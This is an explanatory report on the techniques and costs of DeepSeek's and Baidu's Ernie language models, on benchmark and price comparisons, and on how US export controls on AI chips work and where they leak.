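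V3 has 128 attention heads in each layer, which capture different relationships in the text. If each head stored a key and a value of 128 numbers, each token would require 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per layer. V3 instead compresses the token's internal representation to 512 numbers, stores these with 64 more that encode its position, and rebuilds the keys and values from them as needed. This reduces the total to 576 numbers per layer, about one fifty-seventh as many.

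V4 also merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers combine every 4 tokens into one entry and others every 128. A text of a million tokens, roughly the length of ten novels, takes 250,000 entries in the first kind of layer and about 7,800 in the second. At that length, V4 Pro's cache is a tenth the size of V3.2's.

In V4.1 Flash, groups of layers share one cache, which stores each number in 4 bits. The part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, or 0.89 gigabytes for a million tokens. DeepSeek's first model used 437 times as much per token, which would come to 389 gigabytes for a million tokens, nearly the entire memory of five H800s.

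Even a small cache takes time to search, because ordinary attention compares every new token with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the total work. DeepSeek introduced sparse attention in an experimental version of V3.2 in September 2025 and cut its prices by more than half at the same time. In this method, a small component called an indexer, which needs little computing power, first scores the earlier entries. The model then applies full attention only to those with the highest scores. In the layers that merge every 4 tokens, V4 Pro reads at most 1,024 of the 250,000 entries, plus the latest 128 tokens in full.

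The indexer can miss a passage that matters. DeepSeek found no systematic loss of ability in its own tests of V4.1 Flash, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* says such errors could still cause failures in untested cases.

V4.1 Flash also reduces the computation needed to read text. It has 40 layers, and the upper 20 build their long-range memory from the output of the lower 20. Most of a customer's input therefore needs to pass through only the lower 20 layers, so reading a token uses 8 billion parameters, while writing one uses 16 billion. The design suits AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and read far more text than they write.

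### Calculating with fewer bits

Developers have commonly trained language models with 16-bit numbers. V3 uses 8-bit numbers for most of its large matrix multiplications, which reduces memory use and in theory doubles the speed. But an 8-bit number can take at most 256 values, so rounding errors can build up until training fails.

To limit the errors, DeepSeek rescales the numbers so that the largest one just fits the format. If a whole matrix shared one scale, a single extreme value would shrink the others so much that many would round to zero. V3 therefore uses a separate scale for every 128 intermediate results and for every block of 128 by 128 parameters.

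When the H800 adds up many 8-bit products, it keeps only about 14 bits of precision, and in DeepSeek's test with sums of 4,096 products the error reached nearly 2%. To limit this error, V3's software moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. DeepSeek also kept sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision.

DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. Their prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error of the same models trained with 16-bit numbers, which is less than the normal variation between training runs. In V4, DeepSeek used 4-bit numbers for the experts' parameters. This halves the memory those parameters take up compared with 8-bit numbers, though current chips don't calculate faster with them.

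### How R1 learned to reason

OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 that a model solves harder problems if it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI did not explain how it trained o1, but DeepSeek published its method for training R1, which was based on a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

GRPO compares several answers to the same question. From their scores r, it calculates an advantage A for each answer:

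Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes four answers to 17 × 24 and only one is correct. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Answer | Result | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 408 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
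| 3 | 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 308 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The algorithm makes every token of the first answer more probable and every token of the others less probable, in proportion to the advantage. If three answers had been right, each would have received only +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success therefore has a stronger effect than a common one. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so developers need questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

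A few lucky answers could still push the model too far in one step. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The algorithm maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a token in the correct answer by more than 20% brings no further gain. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

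In the older method, proximal policy optimization, developers also train a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO saves compute by using the group's average score instead. The resulting signal is crude because every token in a correct answer gets the same credit, including tokens in steps that did not help.

DeepSeek first applied the method directly to pretrained V3, using simple rules to check the answers and no examples of good reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for secondary school students, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model began to write longer solutions and check its own work, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek fixed this in R1 by adding examples and further training. R1 scored 79.8% on the contest, against 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek later said this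 extra training cost about $294,000, on top of the cost of V3.

Mathematics and programming suit the method because a computer can check the result. For V4, DeepSeek used GRPO to train a separate specialist model for each area, such as mathematics or coding. It then had a single model make its own attempts at tasks and trained it to imitate all the specialists on those attempts. The final V4.1 Flash model was trained to imitate more than 40 specialists.

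Better post-training can help a smaller model outperform a larger one. In July 2026, DeepSeek post-trained V4 Flash again without changing its architecture, and the smaller model overtook the preview of V4 Pro on independent tests, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*. On 13 August, DeepSeek replaced that preview with a full version of V4 Pro, which did better than V4 Flash on coding tests.

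### What V3 cost to train

V3 became famous for a price of less than $6 million. The figure comes from multiplying the hours that the chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million H800 hours × $2 = $5.576 million

Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours. Extending the length of text that V3 can handle took 119,000, and post-training only 5,000.

The number of chip-hours DeepSeek reported for pretraining V3 is plausible. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so V3's 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens required about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing by the reported chip-hours gives about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip. An H800 can do at most about 990 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, so that speed is achievable with good engineering.

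The figure leaves out much larger costs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* itself excludes earlier research and small-scale experiments with architectures, algorithms and data from the figure. It also does not cover salaries, abandoned training runs or data purchases. V3's post-training used answers from an early R1-type model, and the 5,000 hours do not include training that model.

The rental price of a cluster also differs from the cost of owning one. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, 2,048 H800s would cost about $61 million, not counting the servers, network and building. A company can spread that cost over many models, but it needs the money up front.

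Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the best American comparison, because Meta published the figures. It appeared in July 2024, five months before V3, which outperformed it in DeepSeek's tests. Llama uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations and 30.8 million H100 hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $62 million, or 11 times as much as V3.

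Meta's chips averaged about 342 trillion operations per second, almost exactly the same as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's model therefore cost less because it needed fewer operations, and nearly all of that reduction came from mixture of experts. Llama used 11 times as many parameters per token, but only 5% more tokens. Low-precision arithmetic and clever scheduling helped DeepSeek match Meta's speed on chips with slower connections.

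DeepSeek's advantage over the leading closed models was probably smaller. Google had already said that Gemini 1.5 used mixture of experts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models V3 roughly matched, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By that figure, V3 was several times cheaper to train than an American model about half a year older, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling quickly everywhere.

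### The market shock of January 2025

R1 brought the V3 figure to worldwide attention. DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's list of free apps in the United States, and on 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company until then.

Investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips if $6 million bought a model near the frontier. Many were comparing the cost of one training run with the entire budgets of American laboratories. They also assumed that developers would save the money. Cheaper computing can instead increase demand for chips, because companies train larger models and customers find more uses for them. Nvidia's shares had recovered by the middle of 2025.

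The political dispute was about export controls. One side concluded that they had failed, because a Chinese company had nearly matched the best American models with chips that Washington considered too weak to matter, and the shortage of chips may even have pushed it to find better methods. Amodei disagreed, arguing that V3 fitted the usual decline in costs and that more efficient methods made the controls more important, because each additional chip could do more.

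A hypothetical example shows why both arguments have some merit. Suppose an American laboratory has ten times the compute of a Chinese one, and the compute needed to reach the frontier quadruples each year. If both use the same methods, the Chinese laboratory is about 20 months behind. If it invents a method that makes each operation three times as useful, its lag falls to about 10 months. But DeepSeek published its methods for anyone to use, and once the American laboratory adopts the new method, the lag returns to about 20 months.

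The controls can therefore preserve a lead even when efficiency improves, but they cannot keep a fixed level of ability out of China's reach, because better methods reduce the number of chips needed. Amodei's argument is the stronger one if Washington's aim is to stay ahead, but efficiency gains make it harder to prevent China from ever having a model that can, for example, find dangerous software flaws.

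V3 was also a poor test of the export controls. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, so the model showed what a good team could do with chips bought under the earlier, weaker rules. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

### Why V4 drew a muted response

In April 2026, V4 caused much less alarm than R1 had, although it was a larger technical step. Three researchers discussed why in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Chris McGuire, who studies China and technology there, considered V4 uncompetitive with the American frontier. Even DeepSeek estimated that it was months behind. Anthropic and OpenAI had also announced Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that month, both much stronger than their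 predecessors.

DeepSeek also no longer stood out in China. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 did about as well as V4 Pro on most public tests and cost less. A cheap, capable Chinese model with open weights had been a surprise in January 2025, but by April 2026 there were several.

McGuire saw V4 as evidence that the export controls were working. DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. This is stronger evidence for his view than the lag, because the lag may also reflect differences in money, data and experience. McGuire also noted that the V4 report, unlike V3's, does not name the chips used for training. American officials say the chips were smuggled Nvidia ones.

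Michael Horowitz, also at the Council, expected economic and military power to depend on how quickly organisations adopt AI, and so considered the gap at the frontier the wrong measure. V4 was open and at least four times cheaper than its American competitors, which could speed its adoption. But his argument also depends on chips, because DeepSeek or another company has to run the model for all those users.

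DeepSeek's next step fits a company short of chips. In its September announcement of V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek (2026) said it would phase out V4 Pro and send customers' requests to the new model, at the lower price, until V4.1 Pro was ready. V4.1 Flash uses a third as many parameters as V4 Pro to generate a token and a sixth as many to process an input token.

### The performance and price of V4.1 Flash

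In DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1 Flash matched two leading American models on common programming tasks but fell well behind on harder ones.

| Test | V4.1 Flash | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 90.6 | 89.1 | 88.8 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (tasks needing expert knowledge) | 31.2 | 51.8 | 39.9 |
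| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 36.8 | 56.3 | 44.5 |
| ExploitGym (hacking) | 15.3 | 22.1 | 33.7 |

The narrow leads in the first two rows mean little. On DeepSWE, V4.1 Flash scored between 65.5% and 74.2% depending on the software it worked through. The table gives the highest score, which came from the software that DeepSeek says the test's official rules call for. The deficits in the last three rows are too large for the choice of software to explain easily.

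The difference in price is much clearer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) compared what developers charged in September 2026. Reused input is text that the model has already processed and kept in its cache, and it makes up much of what an agent reads. The last column gives the total price of a job with 1 million tokens of new input, 50 million of reused input and 200,000 of output.

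| Model | New input, per million tokens | Reused input, per million | Output, per million | Example job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $0.42 |
| V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | $0.84 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 | $21.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 | $28.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 | $35.00 |

Even at peak times, the job costs 33 times less with V4.1 Flash than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference comes from reused input, so the compressed cache matters commercially as well as technically. The actual saving depends on how many tokens each model needs. V4.1 Flash writes about two and a half times as much at its highest effort setting, which DeepSeek used for the scores above, as at its lowest. A cheaper model may also cost more in the end if it fails at a hard task that a more expensive one can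 complete.

American companies sell cheap models too. OpenAI charges $0.20 per million tokens of input and $1.20 of output for GPT-5.6 Luna, close to DeepSeek's price. McGuire suspects that Chinese subsidies and distillation from American models also keep DeepSeek's prices down, but he does not estimate how much the subsidies contribute. A model that activates only 8 to 16 billion parameters per token and stores less than a gigabyte for a million tokens would be cheap to run even without subsidies or distillation.

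## Baidu's Ernie models and their changing position

Baidu built its first Ernie model in 2019, four years before Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek. It was also the first large Chinese company to release a rival to ChatGPT. By August 2026 its managers were promising to bring Ernie back to the top tier.

### From research model to chatbot

Ernie stands for "Enhanced Representation through kNowledge IntEgration". MIT Technology Review's *Baidu has a new trick for teaching AI the meaning of language* traces Ernie's approach to BERT, a model that Google created in late 2018. BERT learned by filling in hidden words in a text. Chinese complicates this method because many words consist of two or more characters, and a model can often guess one character from its neighbour without understanding the sentence. Baidu's researchers therefore hid whole words, phrases and names. The change improved the model's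 English too, and Ernie took first place on GLUE, a set of English comprehension tests.

The first Ernie analysed text but could not hold a conversation. Baidu introduced the chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 with a scripted video, which disappointed investors. In October, Robin Li demonstrated Ernie 4.0 live and told the audience that it was "not inferior in any respect to GPT-4" (Fortune, 2023). He asked it about buying property, gave it mathematics problems and had it write a martial arts novel. A few tasks Baidu chose cannot establish that Ernie 4.0 matched GPT-4, but few Chinese competitors could have given the same demonstration at the time.

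### Open and closed models in 2025

Li repeatedly dismissed open-source AI as a "wealth trap" and argued that only closed models could make money, according to ChinaTechNews. A company that publishes its model's weights lets any cloud provider sell the model without paying to train it.

DeepSeek's R1 made this position hard to hold. Fortune (2025) reported that Baidu released Ernie 4.5 and a reasoning model, X1, in March 2025 and made both free for users of its chatbot several weeks earlier than planned. On 30 June, Baidu published the weights of Ernie 4.5. The largest text model in the family had 300 billion parameters but lacked R1's main attraction, writing out a chain of reasoning before answering. Dataconomy's *ERNIE 4.5 300B A47B* reports that the model later scored 15 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, below average for open models of its kind and size.

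Baidu kept its next flagship model, Ernie 5.0, closed. It unveiled a preview on 13 November 2025 and offered it only through its website and its cloud platform, Qianfan. VentureBeat reported that Baidu had published the weights of a small model for interpreting images two days earlier. Baidu was now giving away small models and charging for the large one, much as Alibaba did with Qwen.

### How Ernie 5.0 works

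Baidu trained Ernie 5.0 on text, images, audio and video together from the start, according to the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), whereas many developers train a text model first and add components for images and sound later. Software converts all of this material into tokens, and the model learns to predict the next group of them. For an image, it predicts a coarse version and then finer ones, producing all the tokens for each version at once. It treats a video as a series of such images. It divides each second of sound into 12.5 steps, and for each step it predicts the content first and then details such as the tone of a voice.

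The network is a mixture of experts with about 2.4 trillion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Ernie 5.0*. Fewer than 3% of them, or at most 72 billion, process any one token. All four media share the same experts, and the router has no information about which medium a token comes from. Baidu found that the experts still specialised, mainly by task. The design isn't fully unified, because a separately trained model adds the fine detail to Ernie's low-resolution images and videos.

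Baidu also wanted smaller versions of the model without a new pretraining run for each. By the six-operations rule, pretraining a separate model with half as many active parameters on the same data would add 50% to the training computation. Elastic training instead switches off parts of the large model some of the time, so that the remaining parts learn to work without them.

| What the algorithm reduces | How often | What a smaller version saves |
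|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 25% of the time | Memory and computation |
| Experts the router can choose from | 20% | Memory |
| Experts used for each token | 20% | Computation |

After pretraining, Baidu can extract a smaller model from the large one. One version has about 860 billion parameters, 35.8% of the full model's total, and fewer than 39 billion active parameters, 53.7% of the full model's. It performed almost as well as the full model in Baidu's tests. Keeping all the experts but using only a quarter as many per token made Ernie 5.0 generate text over 15% faster and slightly less accurate. The speedup is modest, probably because attention and the other shared parts take as long as before.

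### How good Ernie 5.0 was

At the preview launch, Baidu showed charts in which Ernie 5.0 matched or beat OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it did not publish the full scores. The February 2026 technical report gives scores for the finished model. The table shows some of them, all from Baidu's own testing.

| Test | Ernie 5.0 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 |
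|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 74.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 69.3 | 28.0 |
| MultiChallenge (instructions in long conversations) | 66.0 | 58.3 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 42.4 |
| SpreadSheetBench (work on spreadsheets) | 40.1 | 34.0 | 27.7 | 55.4 | 35.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 76.2 | 81.7 | 72.9 | 86.3 | 81.1 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics contest) | 79.6 | 93.3 | 81.2 | 93.3 | 86.7 |

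Ernie 5.0 beat GPT-5 on 12 of the 21 text tests in the report, mostly those that involve recalling facts, following instructions or using tools. Baidu's researchers also wrote that it matched or beat GPT-5 on most tests of general reasoning, mathematics and coding. Their scores don't support this, since Ernie was ahead on only three of the ten tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and reasoning.

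The scores Baidu reports for its competitors also vary. In November 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.3% on ChartQA, a test of reading charts, according to *Baidu's Multimodal Bids*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. In February it reported 84.1% for the same model. Ernie 5.0 scored 87.8%, which is 11.5 points above the first figure and 3.7 above the second.

Ernie did better in user votes. On 15 January 2026 it had 1,460 points on Arena, the voting website then known as LMArena, which put it eighth in the world and first among Chinese models, about level with GPT-5.1. The preview had briefly tied for second place the previous autumn, but on only 2,132 votes and with a margin of error of 13 points, according to Aigazine. *Baidu's Multimodal Bids* later placed Ernie behind Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

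Arena's votes and Baidu's tests differ most on mathematics. Voters ranked Ernie 5.0 second in the world in the subject, but it came last of five models on the HMMT contest in Baidu's results. Most Arena visitors probably pose easier problems than the contest contains.

Artificial Analysis's index was much less favourable. The preview scored 29.1, according to Dataconomy's *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview*, which copied the data in March 2026. GPT-5.2 had led the index with 51 in January. The index gives weight to long tasks with software tools, and Ernie succeeded only 25% of the time on a hard set of command-line tasks. Artificial Analysis also measured lower scores than Baidu did on two tests of expert knowledge: 77.7% against 86.4% on GPQA-Diamond, and 12.7% against 25.8% on Humanity's Last Exam. But it measured a score five points higher than Baidu's on LiveCodeBench, so a general bias against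 Ernie is unlikely.

Some of the difference may reflect improvements between the preview and the finished model. *ERNIE 5.0 Thinking Preview* and its Japanese edition show that Artificial Analysis no longer scores the preview because it has no public API. Even so, Ernie 5.0 was strong in conversation but fell behind the leading American models on difficult tasks with checkable answers. The best evidence for this gap is Baidu's own results in mathematics and programming, which the company had no reason to understate.

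### Ernie 5.1 and the return to open weights

Baidu released Ernie 5.1 on 9 May 2026 and said it cost 6% as much to pretrain as similar models, according to CnTechPost's *Baidu releases Ernie 5.1* (2026). Baidu had extracted the model from Ernie 5.0. According to The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs*, it has about a third of Ernie 5.0's total parameters and half of its active ones, which is close to the smaller version in the technical report. The 6% figure therefore excludes most of the computation, which Baidu had already done for Ernie 5.0, so elastic training saves money only if a company needs the large model anyway.

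A preview of Ernie 5.1 ranked 13th on Arena in late April, the highest of any Chinese model, according to LMArena's *Ernie-5.1 from @ErnieforDevs lands at #13 in Text Arena* (2026). It scored 1,476 points, 16 more than Ernie 5.0 had in January, but ranked five places lower because competitors had improved faster. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 1,503 points and would win only about 54% of votes against Ernie 5.1. In a separate ranking of models that search the web, Ernie 5.1 came fourth, again ahead of every other Chinese model.

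With Ernie 5.5, Baidu dropped its policy of keeping new models closed. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) explains that the company published the weights of Flash Base without any post-training so that other developers could add their own. TechNode reported that Flash Preview, the post-trained version, has the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, and that separate terms cover the base model.

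The design draws heavily on DeepSeek's published work. In 37 of the 43 layers, the model merges every 128 tokens into one cache entry, as some layers of DeepSeek V4 do. The other six layers keep an entry for every token and use an indexer to select the relevant ones. A million-token text takes about 6.3 million entries across all layers, compared with 43 million if every layer kept one for each token. Baidu found that, for the same amount of memory, this combination worked better than one that included layers using V4's other method, which merges every 4 tokens.

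Baidu also changed the router. It found that a single router's scores were a poor predictor of which experts helped, especially in the deeper layers. A router also gets no signal about the experts it doesn't select, so it tends to repeat its mistakes. In Ernie 5.5, several routers score the experts together, so a mistake by one matters less.

Baidu's pricing shows that it had DeepSeek in mind. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网, in *低调追赶的文心，一口气打出了快、省、开源三张牌*, lists 2 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens at busy times, and half as much at quiet times. In dollars, these are almost exactly DeepSeek's prices for V4.1 Flash. Baidu then halved its own prices for a limited period.

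Flash Preview came first on two of eight tests and second on four others, but only among the models Baidu chose for comparison. Some of the scores came from the models' own developers. The tests cover programming, spreadsheets and office work, which suggests Baidu has tried to fix Ernie 5.0's weakness in long tasks. The weights are now public, so outsiders can check whether Baidu succeeded.

### Why Baidu lost its early lead

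Baidu declined partly because it stuck to closed models. Developers anywhere could download R1, adapt it and write about it, while they could use Ernie 4.0 only on Baidu's terms. But open weights attract attention to a model that is already good, and the release of Ernie 4.5 did not restore Baidu's position. Alibaba keeps some of its largest models closed and has not declined in the same way. The research firm IDC estimated that Alibaba's cloud business had 46.6% of the Chinese market for access to language models, as 第一财经, the publisher of *百度推出两款文心应用模型* (2026), reported in October.

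Baidu was also slow. Seventeen months passed between Ernie 4.0 and Ernie 4.5, and DeepSeek released both V3 and R1 in that time.

The technical report on Ernie 5.0 points to a more specific weakness, in post-training. Before post-training, Ernie 5.0 beat a DeepSeek V3.2 base model on all 22 language tests Baidu ran, including mathematics and programming. After post-training, DeepSeek's model was ahead on both mathematics contests and on LiveCodeBench, where Ernie went from 7 points ahead to 5 behind. Ernie stayed ahead on the other two programming tests, but its lead on one of them shrank from 27 points to 4. If Baidu's figures are right, the company could pretrain a strong model but gained less from post-training than DeepSeek did in mathematics and some kinds of programming. The comparison is imperfect because DeepSeek's base model was an experimental version and the tests before and after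 post-training used different settings.

Baidu's research spending fell between 2023 and 2025 even though it had ample cash, so lack of money is a weak explanation. 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026) reported that Baidu's finance chief, He Haijian, promised in November 2026 to allocate capital prudently and focus on returns. Baidu chose to limit its spending while DeepSeek and Moonshot were raising billions to build better models.

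Baidu is losing some of the huge audience that was supposed to give Ernie an advantage. Monthly users of its main app fell about 15%, from 708 million in September 2025 to 604 million a year later. These figures count everyone who opens the app, not just people who use Ernie, and other apps may have drawn users away for reasons unrelated to AI. Still, neither Ernie 5.0 nor AI answers in search prevented the decline.

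Search also gives Baidu a conflict of interest that DeepSeek doesn't have. Users who get a direct answer from a chatbot have less reason to click on an advertisement, and advertising made up 62% of revenue in Baidu's general business in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, advertising revenue was down 22%. Baidu attributed a fall in its AI marketing services to competition and to its decision to improve AI search before earning money from it.

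In July 2026 Baidu hired Sun Tianxiang, born in 1997, as the new head of foundation model development. He had led work on MOSS, one of the first open ChatGPT-style models from China. Ernie 5.5 was his first major release at Baidu, so it is too early to judge his effect.

### Cloud computing and driverless cars

Baidu's AI revenue is growing quickly even though Ernie has lost ground. In the third quarter of 2026, AI revenue rose 37% from a year earlier to 13.2 billion yuan, which was 53% of the revenue of Baidu's general business. That share is partly due to falling revenue from the older businesses. Had their revenue held steady, AI would have supplied about 47%.

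Most of the growth came from cloud infrastructure, where revenue rose 94% to 8.2 billion yuan. Revenue from renting out AI chips nearly tripled, according to 杨 (2026) in *百度Q3财报*. Revenue from AI applications was flat at 2.6 billion yuan, and revenue from AI marketing services fell 15% to 2.4 billion. Baidu can profit from the spread of its rivals' models, because customers who rent its computing power do not have to use Ernie. In November, it also opened a marketplace for AI models, and more than 100 suppliers applied to join on the first day.

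Li says Baidu will keep developing frontier models and also adapt models to particular uses. Baidu's driverless taxi service, Apollo Go, depends little on Ernie's place in the rankings. It had reached 30 cities by October 2026, up from 22 a year earlier, and its vehicles had driven more than 390 million kilometres autonomously. Apollo Go has expanded its commercial service without safety drivers in Dubai, and it is testing cars in London with the American ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft.

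## How American chip controls work and where they leak

American controls on AI chips depend mainly on one number, total processing performance, which measures how much arithmetic a chip can do. Sending a chip above the limit to China requires a licence from BIS. Since October 2022, BIS has repeatedly changed the limit, the list of countries and the treatment of Chinese companies abroad, often because buyers and sellers had found legal ways round the previous rules.

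### How the rules measure a chip

The formula for total processing performance (TPP) is

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × length of each number in bits

Nvidia's H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. With 8-bit numbers it works twice as fast, but the numbers are half as long, so the result is the same. The formula uses only "dense" speeds, not the doubled speeds that chipmakers also advertise for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros.

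The main threshold is 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and scores about 2,400. The table uses the manufacturers' published specifications. AMD, which makes the MI325X, is Nvidia's main American competitor.

| Chip | TPP | Data exchange with other chips (GB per second) | Memory speed (GB per second) |
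|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 900 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | about 900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 |

Nvidia could sell the H800 to China without a licence until October 2023, even though the chip's processing performance score is as high as the H100's. The original rules covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and the H800 reaches only 400 gigabytes per second. Slow connections between chips should make a cluster less useful for training, but DeepSeek largely worked around them with V3.

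### The rules from October 2022 to January 2025

BIS released the first rules on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. BIS (2023) restated their purpose as restricting exports that would help China modernise its military and expand surveillance. When companies complained that they had no time to prepare, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

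In October 2023, BIS dropped the condition about connection speed, which brought the H800 under control. It also added a measure called performance density, TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could have split one powerful chip into several small ones that each scored below 4,800. A chip now needs a licence if it scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92. Sellers must also notify BIS before shipping a lower tier of chips to China, which starts at a score of 2,400 or a density of 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below both of these lower limits, with a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

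The same rule extended the controls to more than 40 other countries and to Chinese-owned companies wherever they are. Officials expected to keep revising them, and *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* mentions press reports of updates at least once a year.

The next large change came in December 2024, when BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that advanced AI chips need. The limit is a bandwidth of 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the stack. The type of stack used in the H100 supplies about 7, so the limit covers every generation that AI chips now use. Two of the three main manufacturers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean, but the rule applies to them because BIS claims authority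 over foreign products made with American technology. The control targets Chinese chip designers, who can develop a competitive processor but struggle to obtain memory fast enough to supply it with data.

In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, BIS announced controls that covered most of the world (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). The controls exempted a group of close allies and gave most other countries an allocation of chips. BIS would normally approve licences until a country had used up its allocation and refuse them afterwards. American cloud companies could obtain a general authorisation if they kept at least half of their controlled chips in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied group.

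This "diffusion rule" also covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about ten times the number estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It exempted open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, although it applied export controls to American models in June 2026. Congress's audit office decided in May 2026 that the announcement was also a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The office could not force BIS to enforce the diffusion rule, and BIS formally repealed it in November 2026.

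### The H20 ban and its reversal

The H20 exposed a weakness in the formula, which ignores memory speed. When a model generates text, the chip has to read the active parameters from memory for each new token, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. If it must read 40 gigabytes per token, an H20 can do so 100 times a second and an H100 about 84 times, even though the H100 calculates more than six times as fast. Processing many requests together reduces the H20's advantage, but the H20 was still good for inference and for generating the many trial answers that reinforcement learning requires.

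In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of stock and purchase commitments. BIS can impose a requirement on a single company by letter, so it did not have to change the general threshold. Three months later, the government promised to grant the licences. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. By then Chinese regulators had summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20, and they discouraged Chinese firms from buying it.

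### The January 2026 rule on the H200

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. It had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences, but its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case decisions for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and, narrowly, the MI325X fall within these limits, but the B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, does not.

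The exporter must also meet a series of conditions:

- American customers must not have to wait longer because of the exports, and the chips must not take up factory capacity needed for American orders.
- The total TPP of a product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total shipped to customers in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia has delivered a million H200s to American customers, it can send at most 500,000 to China.
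- The chips must not go to military, intelligence or weapons users, who must not have remote access to them either.
- The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and how it screens its customers, and must list any customers in China and seven other places who will rent the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment in the United States.

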